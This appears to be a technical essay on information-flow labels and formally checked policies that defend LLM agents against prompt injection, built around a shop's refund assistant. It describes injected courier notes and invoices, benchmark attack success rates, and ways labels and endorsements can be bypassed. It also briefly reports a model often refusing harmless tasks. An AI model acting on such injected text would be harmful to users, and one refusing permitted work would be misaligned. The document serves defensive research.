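*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) introduced the standard framework, which gives every file and variable a security class. The model defines which classes of information may flow into which others, and an operator combines the classes of several inputs into the class of the result. Denning's model follows a file's contents after someone has copied them elsewhere, while ordinary access controls only restrict who may open the file.

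If the flow rules let information flow from class a to class b and from b to c, they must also let it flow from a to c, because a program could otherwise get around the ban by copying through b. With a few such conditions, the classes form a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two classes have a single lowest class above both. For example, a report that draws on medical and financial records may go only to places cleared for both. The lattice also makes checking manageable, since a sequence of operations is safe if each operation is safe.

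Denning wanted to stop secrets from leaking. In 1977 Kenneth Biba applied similar labels to *integrity*, to keep out bad data. A database of road routes may be harmless to read, but if emergency planners rely on it, very few people should be able to change it. In Biba's model, low-integrity data must not influence anything that requires higher integrity. The shop's `refund_limit` needs this kind of protection because a customer can do much more harm by setting the limit than by knowing it.

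Software can check labels while a program runs or before it starts. Denning describes Fenton's Data Mark Machine, an abstract computer that stores a label with each memory location and checks the labels at every step. TaintDroid later used run-time tracking to follow private data through smartphone apps. In *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, Denning and Denning showed that a compiler could check a program's flows in advance. Systems for language models now use both approaches.

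### The refund, step by step

A tracking system needs *sources*, where data enters and receives a label, and *sinks*, which are actions that accept only certain labels. The order-lookup tool is a source and the payment is a sink. Between them, *propagation* carries labels from inputs to results, and only an endorsement can raise a label.

The propagation rule applies the trust level T, from the definition of contamination, to every computation. If a function f computes a value from several inputs, then

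T(f(a₁, …, aₙ)) = min(T(a₁), …, T(aₙ))

so the least trusted input sets the label, whether f adds numbers, copies text or writes a summary.

Suppose a courier writes that the box was crushed and that the customer should get 60 euros back. The model summarises the remark, and a badly designed flow takes the refund amount from the summary and caps it at `refund_limit`.

| Value | Where it comes from | Label |
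|---|---|---|
| `user_auth` = true | Login service | Trusted |
| `refund_limit` = 100 | Developer's settings | Trusted |
| `order_total` = 95 | Shop's database | Trusted |
| `order_notes` | Courier's remark | Untrusted |
| `damage_summary` | Model's summary of `order_notes` | Untrusted |
| `proposed_refund` = 60 | The smaller of `refund_limit` and the sum in `damage_summary` | Untrusted |

The summary has the same label as the remark, though it may sound more official. In the last row, the flow combines a trusted 100 with an untrusted 60, so the result is untrusted. The payment rule requires trusted inputs, so it rejects the result. The courier chose the amount, and the rule would reject it even if 60 euros were correct. A range check would have let the payment through, because 60 is below both the limit and the order total.

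A shop that stopped there would never pay a refund. The customer with the broken lamp asks for 40 euros, and that number comes from her own message, which is untrusted too. The shop therefore adds an endorsement, a piece of ordinary code that checks the following before it raises the label:

- `user_auth` is true, and the order system confirms that the order is hers.
- The amount is a positive number no higher than `refund_limit`.
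- The amount and all earlier refunds on the order add up to no more than `order_total`.
- The money will go back to the card that paid.

These checks use only trusted values, apart from the requested amount. When they pass, the code writes 40 to a new variable, `approved_refund`, with a trusted label and a record of the checks. The payment then goes out. Her original message stays untrusted, so another flow can't reuse its contents without checking them.

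The endorsement doesn't prove that the lamp is broken. A dishonest customer could still claim up to 95 euros for it, and the shop has decided to accept that risk. If the shop wanted evidence of damage, it could ask for a photo or have staff look at the case.

### What changes when a language model is involved

Software can follow each value through ordinary code from one operation to the next. Nobody can yet do this reliably inside a language model, where any word in the input might affect any word in the output. It is therefore safest to assume that everything the model writes depends on everything it has read. Once the model has read the courier's remark, all its later replies and tool calls are untrusted, even if the customer is now asking about opening hours.

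Biba described the same difficulty for ordinary programs. In one version of his model, a program's integrity level drops to that of the least reliable data it has read and never recovers. The program can therefore lose access to files it needs, and the only remedy is a restart.

The usual approach for language models is the *dual-LLM pattern*, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A quarantined model with no access to tools reads the untrusted text. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools, and it refers to the text only by variable name, so it can pass the text along without ever reading it.

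Other researchers try to estimate which inputs influenced a response. Siddiqui and colleagues proposed finding the influential messages and regenerating the response from those alone, which can justify a more permissive label. NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), tries to trace influence through the model. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that running a model several times or reasoning over variables considerably slows an agent.

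### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that combines labels with the dual-LLM pattern. FIDES keeps a label for the model's current context and separate labels for messages, tool calls, arguments and results. When a tool returns an order, for example, FIDES compares each field's label with the context's label. It leaves a trusted order total visible but stores an untrusted remark in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

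The main model can pass the variable's name to another tool, and FIDES then fills in the value along with its label. If the main model needs the content of the remark, it can query a quarantined model, whose output goes into another variable. The main model can also open a variable itself, but this lowers the label of the context. Before each tool call, a policy engine that uses no language model checks the labels. Policies can set different rules for different arguments, so the recipient of a message may have to come from a trusted context while the body may include text from a web page.

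FIDES can also endorse data based on its type. A yes-or-no answer can carry only one bit of influence, and a choice from a short list only slightly more, so a policy may accept such answers when they are derived from untrusted text but reject free text.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings and attacks hidden in the data that the agent reads. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a plain agent without policy checks and 21 succeeded against FIDES without them. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. (AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes against FIDES, which the researchers ruled out after reading the logs.)

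The cost shows up in the share of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Plain agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the plain agent's task completion rate fell from 84 to 42 per cent when the checks were on, while FIDES reached 50 per cent. Hiding untrusted text in variables therefore recovered 8 of the 42 percentage points lost. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41 to 68 per cent.

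The result of zero successful attacks depended partly on how the fields were labeled. AgentDojo has no trust labels of its own, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This guaranteed that the labels covered every attack, whereas an organization deploying the system has to guess where attacks might come from. The tested version also left out the restricted answer types, so these results don't show how well that form of endorsement works.

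### CaMeL

CaMeL, published in 2025 by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, separates planning from data more fully than FIDES does. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python before the agent has read any outside text. A special interpreter then runs the program, calling the quarantined model wherever text needs reading. Each value carries *capabilities*, which record where it came from and who may receive it.

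According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL's policies are Python functions that inspect a tool call and its arguments, then allow or deny the call and give a reason. They can express conditions that a simple comparison of labels can't. But the protection then depends on someone having written every tool's policy correctly, as Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA*.

Two other groups have measured CaMeL on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted run of CaMeL over the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but without an attack CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, a competing system. The adaptation may have put CaMeL at some disadvantage.

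In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without its policies. It completed 18 of 48 runs on each of two models with policies, compared with 32 and 34 without them. Of the completed attack runs, none of 588 succeeded with policies and 5 of 622 succeeded without them. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from planning before reading. The label checks stopped the last few attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half.

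That result reflects the benchmark more than the value of labels. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack needed a tool call or file read that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. But a fixed plan offers no protection against a poisoned `refund_limit`, because the plan should include paying a refund and only the amount is wrong.

Newer models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports results on 112 tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench. CaMeL lowered the success rate of GPT-5.5 from 87.5 to 82.1 per cent, and that of the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 64.3 to 20.5. The trend isn't smooth, since Claude Fable 5 fell from 88.4 to 67.0, but that model often refused harmless tasks. In a separate comparison of 45 tasks without refusals, it scored 91.1 per cent without CaMeL and 84.4 with it.

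### Labels that last beyond one request

FIDES and CaMeL were designed mainly for single tasks. SPA, by Girrens and Wang, deals with agents that keep results for later. In their example, a user asks an agent to fetch and remember an invoice on Monday, then to pay it on Tuesday. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. If the agent stores the number without its label, Tuesday's payment appears to rely on the agent's own records.

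SPA stores the value and label together. When the user returns, the planning model receives a description of each stored item but neither its contents nor its label. It writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step, and SPA checks all the flows before any tool runs. If the plan passes, the interpreter fetches the stored value with its original label. If the plan fails, SPA ends the request without letting the model revise it, because repeated attempts would let the model adjust a bad plan until it passed.

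*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had recommended a dedicated language of this kind, arguing that Python's exceptions and dynamic types make programs hard to check in advance.

With SPA's approach, the note about the lamp dealer that the shop's assistant saved in March would still be untrusted in June. The model could mention the note, but a purchase that required a trusted supplier would fail.

Girrens and Wang extended AgentDojo with tasks that span several requests. With label checks on, attacks succeeded in 0.2 per cent of cases on the extended benchmark and never on the original. But the checks also cut the task completion rate from 62.5 to 35.3 per cent on the extended benchmark and from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent on the original. Most of the lost tasks needed to use an outside value in an action that required a trusted one, as the refund assistant routinely does.

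The LLMbda calculus of Garby and colleagues, a small programming language for agents, labels every value and also the conversation itself, whose label covers everything that has gone into it. A program can *fork* the conversation, let the model read an untrusted remark in the copy, and discard the copy so that the main conversation keeps its label. It can also clear the conversation. These operations let a programmer write the dual-LLM pattern as one of many possible programs instead of adopting it as a fixed architecture.

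Garby and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that untrusted values can affect only results labeled untrusted, except through explicit endorsements or by changing whether the program finishes. Their test agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Across three models, the attack succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses an existing Haskell library to track both secrecy and influence. An agent that has read untrusted data can keep using tools as long as its labels allow each call. Enforcing policies again sharply reduced the number of tasks completed. Garby and colleagues cite results on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where the system completed 15 of 21 without policies and 8 with them.

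*CaMeLoT* addresses a different weakness. It calls CaMeL's policies "temporally local" because they check one step at a time, and it uses temporal logic to state rules about sequences of actions. Such a rule could stop the third 40-euro refund on the 95-euro lamp, even if each payment had trusted inputs.

### Use in agent frameworks

On 20 May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) shows how a developer labels the data that a tool returns and marks sensitive tools as closed to untrusted input. The framework combines the labels of everything the model has read during a run and checks them before each tool call. By default, it hides untrusted results behind variable names. A developer can turn enforcement off and use the labels to see what the framework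 would have blocked, which seems a sensible way to start.

Forgetting to label a tool is an obvious danger, and Microsoft has given conflicting descriptions of what happens when a label is missing. According to its May post, the framework treats an unlabelled tool as trusted, but according to its documentation, unlabelled tool output is untrusted by default. A team should test what its own version does.

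Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental support for the technique in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, and in the server that connects agents to GitHub. The server labels material from public repositories as untrusted and material from private ones as trusted. This rule is easy to apply but coarse. If an employee pastes a customer's email into a private repository, the server labels the email as trusted.

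The same post gives a good example of secrecy labels. An assistant reads one email that only Alex and Priya may see and another that only Alex and Marco may see. Only someone allowed to read both emails may see a reply based on both, which leaves only Alex, so the assistant can't send it to Marco without asking. In the shop, a similar rule could keep one customer's address out of another customer's conversation.

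### When everything becomes untrusted

The most common complaint about these systems is that labels spread until the system can't do anything useful, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls *label explosion*. Microsoft reports the same problem in its own framework, where one untrusted text makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes it. The problem is worse for a refund assistant than for most agents, because the customer's first message is already untrusted for many purposes.

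Defenders can use variables and quarantined models to keep untrusted text out of the main context, and can label fields individually so that a courier's remark doesn't taint the order total next to it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that record how much influence each source had, instead of a plain yes or no. It also suggests that a verified signature, such as one from a known software maintainer, could justify giving a document a more trusted label.

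The benchmark results support the first of these replies, since FIDES with checks did better on average than a plain agent with checks. They also show a substantial remaining loss, some of it deliberate. Many AgentDojo banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, and a system that did so without a further check would break its own rule. A shop can design its application to avoid such tasks, for instance by never letting free text decide an amount. The loss could therefore be much smaller in a narrow application like the refund assistant than on a benchmark that ranges from travel to Slack.

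### Influence through a branch

A value can influence another without being copied to it. Denning's example is a line that sets b to 0 if a equals 0. If b was not 0 beforehand, anyone who reads b afterwards learns whether a was 0. Denning calls this an *implicit flow*, and it occurs even when the assignment doesn't run.

Suppose the shop has a variable `needs_staff`, which starts as false. A flow sets it to true if `order_notes` mentions a dispute. The developer wrote both values, so a simple tracker would mark both as trusted, even though the courier's text determines which one is used.

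Fenton's machine handles part of this by giving the current point in the program its own label. While the program is inside a branch that depends on untrusted data, everything it writes becomes untrusted, so a "true" in `needs_staff` would have the correct label. But if the note doesn't mention a dispute, the branch never runs, and `needs_staff` keeps its original "false" with a trusted label. Someone who could remove the mention of a dispute would get a trusted "false" that lets the refund skip review.

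Garby and colleagues found this gap in CaMeL, which updates a variable's label only on the branch the program takes. They also found that inserting untrusted values into text could make them trusted, and that CaMeL retries failed plans outside the tracked part of the program, where each retry can leak a little information.

Their own language prevents the problem by forbidding code in an untrusted branch to write to a trusted variable. The flow would stop with an error, and the developer would have to declare `needs_staff` untrusted from the start. SPA includes dependencies on branches when it checks a plan in advance, so it doesn't have to wait to see which branch runs.

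Costa and colleagues deliberately do not block some implicit flows in FIDES, so an observer might learn something about secret data from the order in which the agent calls its tools. They argue that blocking this leak would rule out almost any public action after the agent had read a secret. The gap is smaller for integrity, because a tool call takes on the label of the context in which the model chose it.

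Plans for more complicated tasks have more branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a desktop computer. Its plans averaged 39.7 branches, 24.2 of which depended on a model's answer, compared with an average of 3.7 branches on AgentDojo. Even if the plan never changes, someone who controls what the model sees may be able to choose which branches the agent follows.

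### Endorsements that let the wrong value through

An endorsement deliberately lets untrusted data past the defence, so a mistake there undoes the rest. Limiting the size of an answer helps only in some cases. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so picking one of eight complaint categories passes on at most three bits. That is harmless if the category only decides which department gets the case. For `user_auth`, even one bit is too much, so the shop should judge an endorsement by what the value controls.

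The two attacks that got past the agent built by Garby and colleagues involved a bad endorsement. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Disabling endorsements blocked this attack but also reduced the number of completed runs, from 36 to 30 of 48 on one model and from 31 to 26 on another.

Garby and colleagues reply that their endorsements are at least visible. A reviewer can search for each one, much as PHP programmers could find the line that copied user input once `register_globals` was removed. The planning model also writes the endorsements before it has seen any outside data, and the proof guarantees that endorsing an untrusted value can't release a secret. These are advantages, but for payments the shop would do better to have a developer write the endorsement than a model.

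The Agent Framework can also let a person review a blocked tool call, through an approval request that lists the tool and the label that caused the block. Microsoft concedes that these requests are still coarse, and it warns elsewhere that constant approvals make people less attentive. "Untrusted content in context" is unlikely to mean much to shop staff, who would find it more useful to be told that the refund amount came from a courier's note.

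### The customer as a source

FIDES, CaMeL and SPA normally treat the user's request as trusted. This suits a personal assistant but not the refund assistant, which can't rely on a customer's claim that she has logged in.

The lattice can handle this without much change. Costa and colleagues mention that an integrity label can be a set of possible writers instead of a simple "trusted" or "untrusted". When a function combines two values, the sets merge:

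W(f(a, b)) = W(a) ∪ W(b)

Each sink then lists the writers it accepts. A payment sink that accepts only the developer, the login service and the order system rejects the `proposed_refund` of 60 euros, because its writers are {developer, courier}. A flow that looks up an order can accept an order number from the customer, while `user_auth` accepts only the login service. This fits the idea that trust depends on both the writer and the variable. The FIDES experiments used only the two-level version for integrity, so they don't show how much harder the richer labels are to maintain.

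The shop would still need the ordinary rails that examine content, because correctly labeled text can be harmful. A customer can collect a forbidden procedure through several innocent questions without breaking any label rule, since every message correctly carries her name. A courier's remark can also lead the quarantined model to write a misleading summary without breaking a label rule. If the shop lets untrusted summaries appear in replies, the customer may read something false. Girrens and Wang explicitly leave attacks from the user's own prompt out of scope, and Microsoft presents FIDES as an addition to its other safety advice.

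### Labels on the guardrail's own variables

The systems differ in what they label, and in what they assume about the user.

| System | What carries a label | The user's messages |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Messages, tool calls, arguments, results and the agent's variables | Trusted by default |
| CaMeL | Values in the program that the planning model writes | Trusted |
| SPA | Values in the plan and results stored for later requests | Trusted |
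| LLMbda | Every value in the program, and the conversation | Trusted unless the program labels them |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Content, tool results and the current context | Trusted unless the developer labels them |

All five systems label the agent's data, but none is designed to label a guardrail runtime's own state, such as its login flags, risk scores and stored verdicts. SPA comes closest in keeping labels across requests, and LLMbda comes closest in covering the conversation. A guardrail written in LLMbda would also have labels on its own variables, but Garby and colleagues tested an agent rather than a guardrail.

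The same rules could apply to a guardrail runtime. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, lists memory updates among the actions that untrusted data should not control, and a write to `refund_limit` is much like a memory update. A runtime could add the set of writers to each `ContextUpdate` event and merge the sets whenever a flow computes a new value. The labels would need the same protection as the values, because a caller who could edit them could mark her own text as trusted.

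A strict rule about implicit flows would stop the shop from paying any refunds. The shop pays a refund only if `risk_score` is below 0.7, and the customer's messages help to set that score, so every payment would depend on an untrusted value.

The way out is to look at how the score enters the decision. Let A be the checks on trusted values and B the check that the score is low. The shop pays if

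A and B

are both true. A customer who manipulates the score can make B true, but she still gets nothing that A would refuse. At worst the shop loses the extra protection of the score. It can reasonably endorse this result. If instead the shop paid when

A or B

was true, she could use the score to get a refund that A would have refused, which is why a low score must never replace the login check. An automatic checker could tell these two cases apart without judging a single message.

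## Checking changes to state before they take effect

Labels record where a value came from, but each flow still has to check them, and a developer may forget the check in one flow out of twenty. In a stricter design, the flows and the model can only propose changes, and a separate component carries out a change if trusted records justify it. This design reviews each change before it takes effect, unlike Xu and colleagues' StateGuard system, which reviews an agent's changes after a conversation.

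Let s(t) be the state, a a proposed change, F the update rule and D the decision. Then

s(t+1) = F(s(t), a) if D(s(t), a) = allow

s(t+1) = s(t) otherwise

For the refund assistant, "pay 40 euros on this order" and "set `refund_limit` to 1,000" would both be proposals. D could admit the payment after consulting the login service and the order system. It would refuse the new limit, because no rule lets a conversation change that value.

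### An idea from accounting

In April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that security research had served the military's need for secrecy and neglected businesses' need for correct records. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, held that October, sums up their proposal as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

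In the Clark–Wilson model, people can change protected data only by running approved procedures, much as a bookkeeper enters each payment twice to keep the books balanced. Other procedures check that the data is valid. If the data is valid at the start and every approved procedure preserves validity, the data remains valid after any number of steps.

The shop could define "valid" to mean that the refunds on an order never exceed `order_total`. A new order has no refunds, so it starts out valid. If the only procedure that can pay a refund rejects any refund that would bring the sum above the total, the rule holds whatever the model proposes, as long as two payments can't run at the same time.

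An approved procedure may take unchecked input, such as an amount the customer typed, but like an endorsement, it must either turn that input into valid data or reject it. The model also includes a list of who may run which procedure on which data, and whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. For an agent, this suggests that the language model proposing a payment should not also write the payment rules or record the approvals.

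### How LeanGuard decides on a tool call

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) apply a similar approach to tool calls. They wrote the policies and the decision procedure in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs.

The language model proposes an ordinary tool call, and the host program holds it back. An adapter written for the application takes a snapshot of the backend, such as a shop's order database, then checks the arguments and derives the facts the policy needs, such as who owns the order. Text in a tool's output never counts as evidence, so a note planted in an order saying the customer has approved a charge may mislead the model but can't satisfy a policy rule.

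When an action needs the customer's consent, the host records her answer with the exact action, its arguments and a digest of the relevant state. The confirmation works once, for that action only. This should prevent failures like the one reported on the Moveworks forum, where one "Yes" appeared to answer two questions.

A policy contains *permits*, which authorise a class of actions, *requirements*, which must also hold, and *forbids*, which block an action outright. LeanGuard allows a call only if

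(some permit holds) ∧ (every applicable requirement holds) ∧ (no applicable forbid holds) ∧ (no rule produced an error)

The last condition matters when data is missing. Suppose a rule allows a refund if the order is *not* under dispute, but the lookup of the order's dispute status fails. In many programming languages, "not" applied to a missing value gives "true", so the rule would allow the refund. LeanGuard treats the missing value as an error and denies the call.

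Rules can also require that something was true at the previous relevant event, that it happened at least once, or that a condition has held ever since some event. A developer can limit each requirement to a time window, and to one customer, conversation or order. For instance, the retail policy requires the agent to read an order's status before changing it.

Before an admitted call runs, LeanGuard records a reservation for it. If the connection drops and nobody knows whether the call succeeded, the reservation stays and the runtime does not retry. If a customer presses the refund button twice, the runtime would find the first proposal's reservation when it checks the second, provided it makes each decision and records the reservation in one step.

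### What the proof covers

Sankar and colleagues used temporal logic, a mathematical language for statements about sequences of events, to define what their rules mean. They proved that the program that evaluates the rules agrees with this definition for every policy and every history. So if LeanGuard allows a call, the call satisfies the policy. Lean checks the proofs when a developer builds the policy, so calls don't wait for a proof.

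The proof rules out bugs such as a time window that starts from the wrong event. The safety of an actual refund depends on further assumptions that Lean doesn't check:

- The adapter reports the backend's state correctly.
- Every tool call that matters goes through LeanGuard.
- The policy expresses what the shop wants.
- The confirmation records reflect what the customer agreed to.

If a developer had the adapter read `user_auth` from the conversation instead of the login service, LeanGuard could approve a stranger's refund even though the theorem would still be true. The proof covers the evaluator but not its inputs, so a contaminated value does as much harm as it would without the proof.

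Some failures of this kind occurred in the experiments, where a separate model call stood in for the confirmation screen. An audit found cases where the model had produced the wrong evidence, such as an approval that left out the user's payment limit.

*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a controller that refuses any step not enabled in the current state, however persuasively the model words its request. The guarantee does not cover data leaks through permitted actions or cases where a person approves something malicious.

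### Results on two benchmarks

The first benchmark, τ²-bench, simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company, each with a written policy. Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models on 278 tasks each. The second benchmark, DTap, tests agents with prompt injections placed in the user's request (direct) or in material the agent reads (indirect).

| | No guard | LeanGuard with feedback |
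|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: forbidden calls that took effect | At least 33 | 0 |
| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| DTap: successful direct attacks | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap: successful indirect attacks | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| DTap: harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

LeanGuard runs only the calls its policy allows, so the count of zero forbidden calls follows from its design. The unguarded result is more informative, because the 33 forbidden calls came from only 28 of 1,390 conversations, or 2 per cent. With the guard, the agents completed about 25 fewer tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the loss was in retail, where the completion rate fell from 73.9 to 66.0 per cent.

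A language model acting as judge still flagged 6.5 per cent of the guarded conversations for breaking the written policy, compared with 9.7 per cent without a guard. Some of these flags were wrong because the judge lacked some of the evidence. Others concerned rules that nobody had translated into Lean, such as when to transfer a customer to a person.

The DTap results look better than they are because Sankar and colleagues let the agents read data but not change it. This made it hard to trick the agents into harmful writes, but it also stopped them from booking trips or placing trades. In travel, finance and legal work, the guarded agents completed none of the harmless tasks. Even excluding the medical results, which were made worse by a problem with patient registration, the completion rate fell from 60.2 to 24.3 per cent.

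Telecom is the fairest test because its harmless tasks rarely need a write. The success rate of direct attacks there fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent, and the agents completed as many harmless tasks as before. The experiment doesn't show how much protection would remain if the agents could make the writes that the other jobs require.

LeanGuard allowed no call that changed anything in any of the 289 attacks that succeeded despite the guard. The harm was in the agent's reply, such as a wrong bill amount or a request for card details under a false pretext. The shop would need output rails for such replies.

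### Helping the agent after a refusal

LeanGuard can block a call without explanation, or name the failed rule and add a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". On τ²-bench, hints reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. Agents later met the missing requirement and completed the action in 9.1 per cent of cases with hints, up from 5.5 per cent without them.

LeanGuard also includes a search for a *repair*, a nearby call that the policy allows and still does what the user wanted. If the shop has already refunded 40 euros on the 95-euro lamp and the model proposes refunding 60 more, a repair might reduce the amount to 55. Lean proves that the policy allows the new call without involving the language model.

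Of 1,613 refusals, 252 were due to the arguments of the call. The search found a repair for 88 of these, in a median of 2 milliseconds. In 64 of the 88, the repair sent a refund to the original payment method. The search ran only on recorded conversations, so its effect on live agents is unknown. A live system should ask the customer again, since she agreed to 60 euros, not 55.

Hints conflict with NVIDIA's security guidelines, which recommend that systems "fail gracefully and secretly". Under those guidelines, an error message should not reveal which service the model called or why the call failed, because the user may be able to extract anything the model knows. The shop could resolve the conflict by giving hints only about steps an honest customer can take. For example, it could say "Please log in", which reveals nothing sensitive, but not "your `risk_score` is above 0.7", which an attacker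 could use to stay below the threshold.

### Controls for a smaller system

A shop can adopt much of this without writing any Lean. NVIDIA's guidelines begin with a "golden rule" of treating the model as a web browser under the user's complete control and all its output as untrusted. Few developers would let a browser set `refund_limit`, so by this rule the model shouldn't set it either. The following controls apply the rule to stored state.

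| Control | Failure it addresses | In the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| One permitted writer for each security variable | Another flow or a model sets a value that later checks trust | Only the login service can set `user_auth` to true |
| Narrow scope | One bad write reaches many flows or customers | No customer's session can write an `app:` value |
| Expiry and reset | A wrong or outdated value stays until something overwrites it | `user_auth` returns to false after 15 minutes and at logout |
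| Re-reading the authoritative record | The stored copy no longer matches the original | The payment flow fetches the limit from the shop's settings for every refund |
| A log of every write | Nobody can tell who set a value or what it affected | Each entry has the old and new values, the writer and the time |
| Denial when state is missing | A failed lookup counts as permission | No payment goes out if the order system doesn't answer |

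Re-reading a value from its source each time it is needed is probably the most effective protection. In the earlier example of a limit wrongly raised to 1,000 euros, the assistant would have paid only the 90-euro refund if the payment flow had fetched the limit from the settings each time. The wrong limit would still be in the stored state, but no payment would depend on it. Signing the stored copy would not remove that dependence.

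NVIDIA similarly recommends that every call to another service run with the user's own authorisation, and that the interface to that service check it. The order system would then refuse to open another user's order even if `user_auth` were wrongly true.

Expiry limits how long a wrong value can do damage, but the value after expiry has to be the strict one, such as `false` for `user_auth`. If `risk_score` reset to zero, an attacker could clear it by waiting. A missing score should likewise count as high, and a missing `refund_limit` as zero. The same reset code therefore shouldn't run on every variable.

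*Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, by NVIDIA's red team, recommends giving an agent short-lived, narrowly scoped access tokens and revoking them when the task ends. A token that expires by itself protects the shop even if the runtime fails to reset a variable. The red team also found that defences enforced by a language model routinely fail, and it wants controls enforced where the model can't reach them.

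NVIDIA's guidelines list details to log for each call to an outside service, including the text that triggered the call, the resulting parameters, and the authorisation for it, with its scope and expiry. The guidelines don't cover writes to state such as `refund_limit`, but a runtime should log the same details for those.

NVIDIA also advises against letting a model make lasting changes when there is another way. In its example, the assistant offers a link to a pre-filled appointment form. The shop's assistant could likewise fill in a refund form for the customer to submit from her own account page.

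### Between the check and the payment

A freshly read value can still change before the system acts on it, as happened with the customer's two simultaneous refund requests. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (2026) states formally that whether an action is allowed depends on the state in which it takes effect, which may differ from the state that was checked.

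In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied this flaw in language model agents. They judged that 56 of 66 tasks from AgentDojo could lead an agent to act on outdated information. In the Slack tasks, merging two tools into one operation cut the average gap between check and use from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. Merging tools, rewriting prompts and detecting the flaw automatically together reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12 to 8 per cent, or from about eight runs to about five on 66 tasks.

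This evidence is thin, and there is little more. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, lists only one other paper on the problem. But the basic remedy is old and doesn't depend on language models. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) requires a guard to check and commit against the same version of the state, or to check again if the version has changed. This prevents collisions, whereas shortening the gap between check and commit only makes them less likely. The shop's database could give each order a version number. A payment checked against version 7 would then go through only if the order was still at version 7.

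### What the checks cost

Checks written in ordinary code are fast. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), each one took less than 0.2 milliseconds. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that its checks changed the average running time on τ²-bench by less than 7 per cent. Using a language model as the judge is much slower. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a guard for coding agents that consulted a model about eight times per task, which lengthened the average task from 60 to 108 seconds.

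Re-reading records adds a database query to each decision, which is a small burden for a shop that pays a few refunds an hour. Reusing earlier decisions would save time, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that doing so without considering the current context gives attackers an opportunity. Checking low-risk calls less thoroughly has a similar weakness, because the system must first classify calls by risk.

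The controls interrupt customers. Someone who takes 20 minutes to find her receipt has to log in again. If a confirmation is tied to the state of an order, the shop has to ask again when the order changes. And if the shop doesn't know whether a refund went through, the reservation blocks another attempt until somebody finds out.

Someone also has to write the policies. LeanGuard's three policies for τ²-bench contain 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean, drafted with an AI tool and corrected by hand. Rules can interact in ways their author didn't intend. A test policy in *AGENTCAP* allowed customers to be deleted under certain conditions, but two of its rules conflicted, so nobody could use the permission.

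Broadening a permission can stop an agent from doing something it could do before. In an example from *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the system checks the permissions in that order and uses up the first one that fits. If a developer extends the permission for B to cover either file, deleting A uses it up, and the agent can no longer delete B. Agenra checks such revisions before they take effect. In a test with 51 revisions, it certified all 21 that kept every existing task working and none of the 30 that didn't.

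In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about the effort required. In three benchmarks with clearly stated rules, ordinary code could enforce 74 per cent of the requirements, and 95 per cent of those needed only simple checks, mostly of a tool's arguments. Deciding on the rules may be harder, since 85 per cent of 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security stated no requirement precise enough to verify.

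The most serious drawback of these checks is that they can refuse legitimate requests, and the evidence on this is mixed. Hong and colleagues found that such checks kept task completion steady or improved it, perhaps because a clear refusal prompts the agent to try something better. LeanGuard's agents did somewhat worse, especially in retail. The models may partly explain the difference. Hong and colleagues mention GPT-4o and GPT-5, while the smallest Qwen model recovered only 5 of 276 refused actions, even with hints. The policy probably contributed too, since one retail rule was stricter than the benchmark required and stopped 158 calls.

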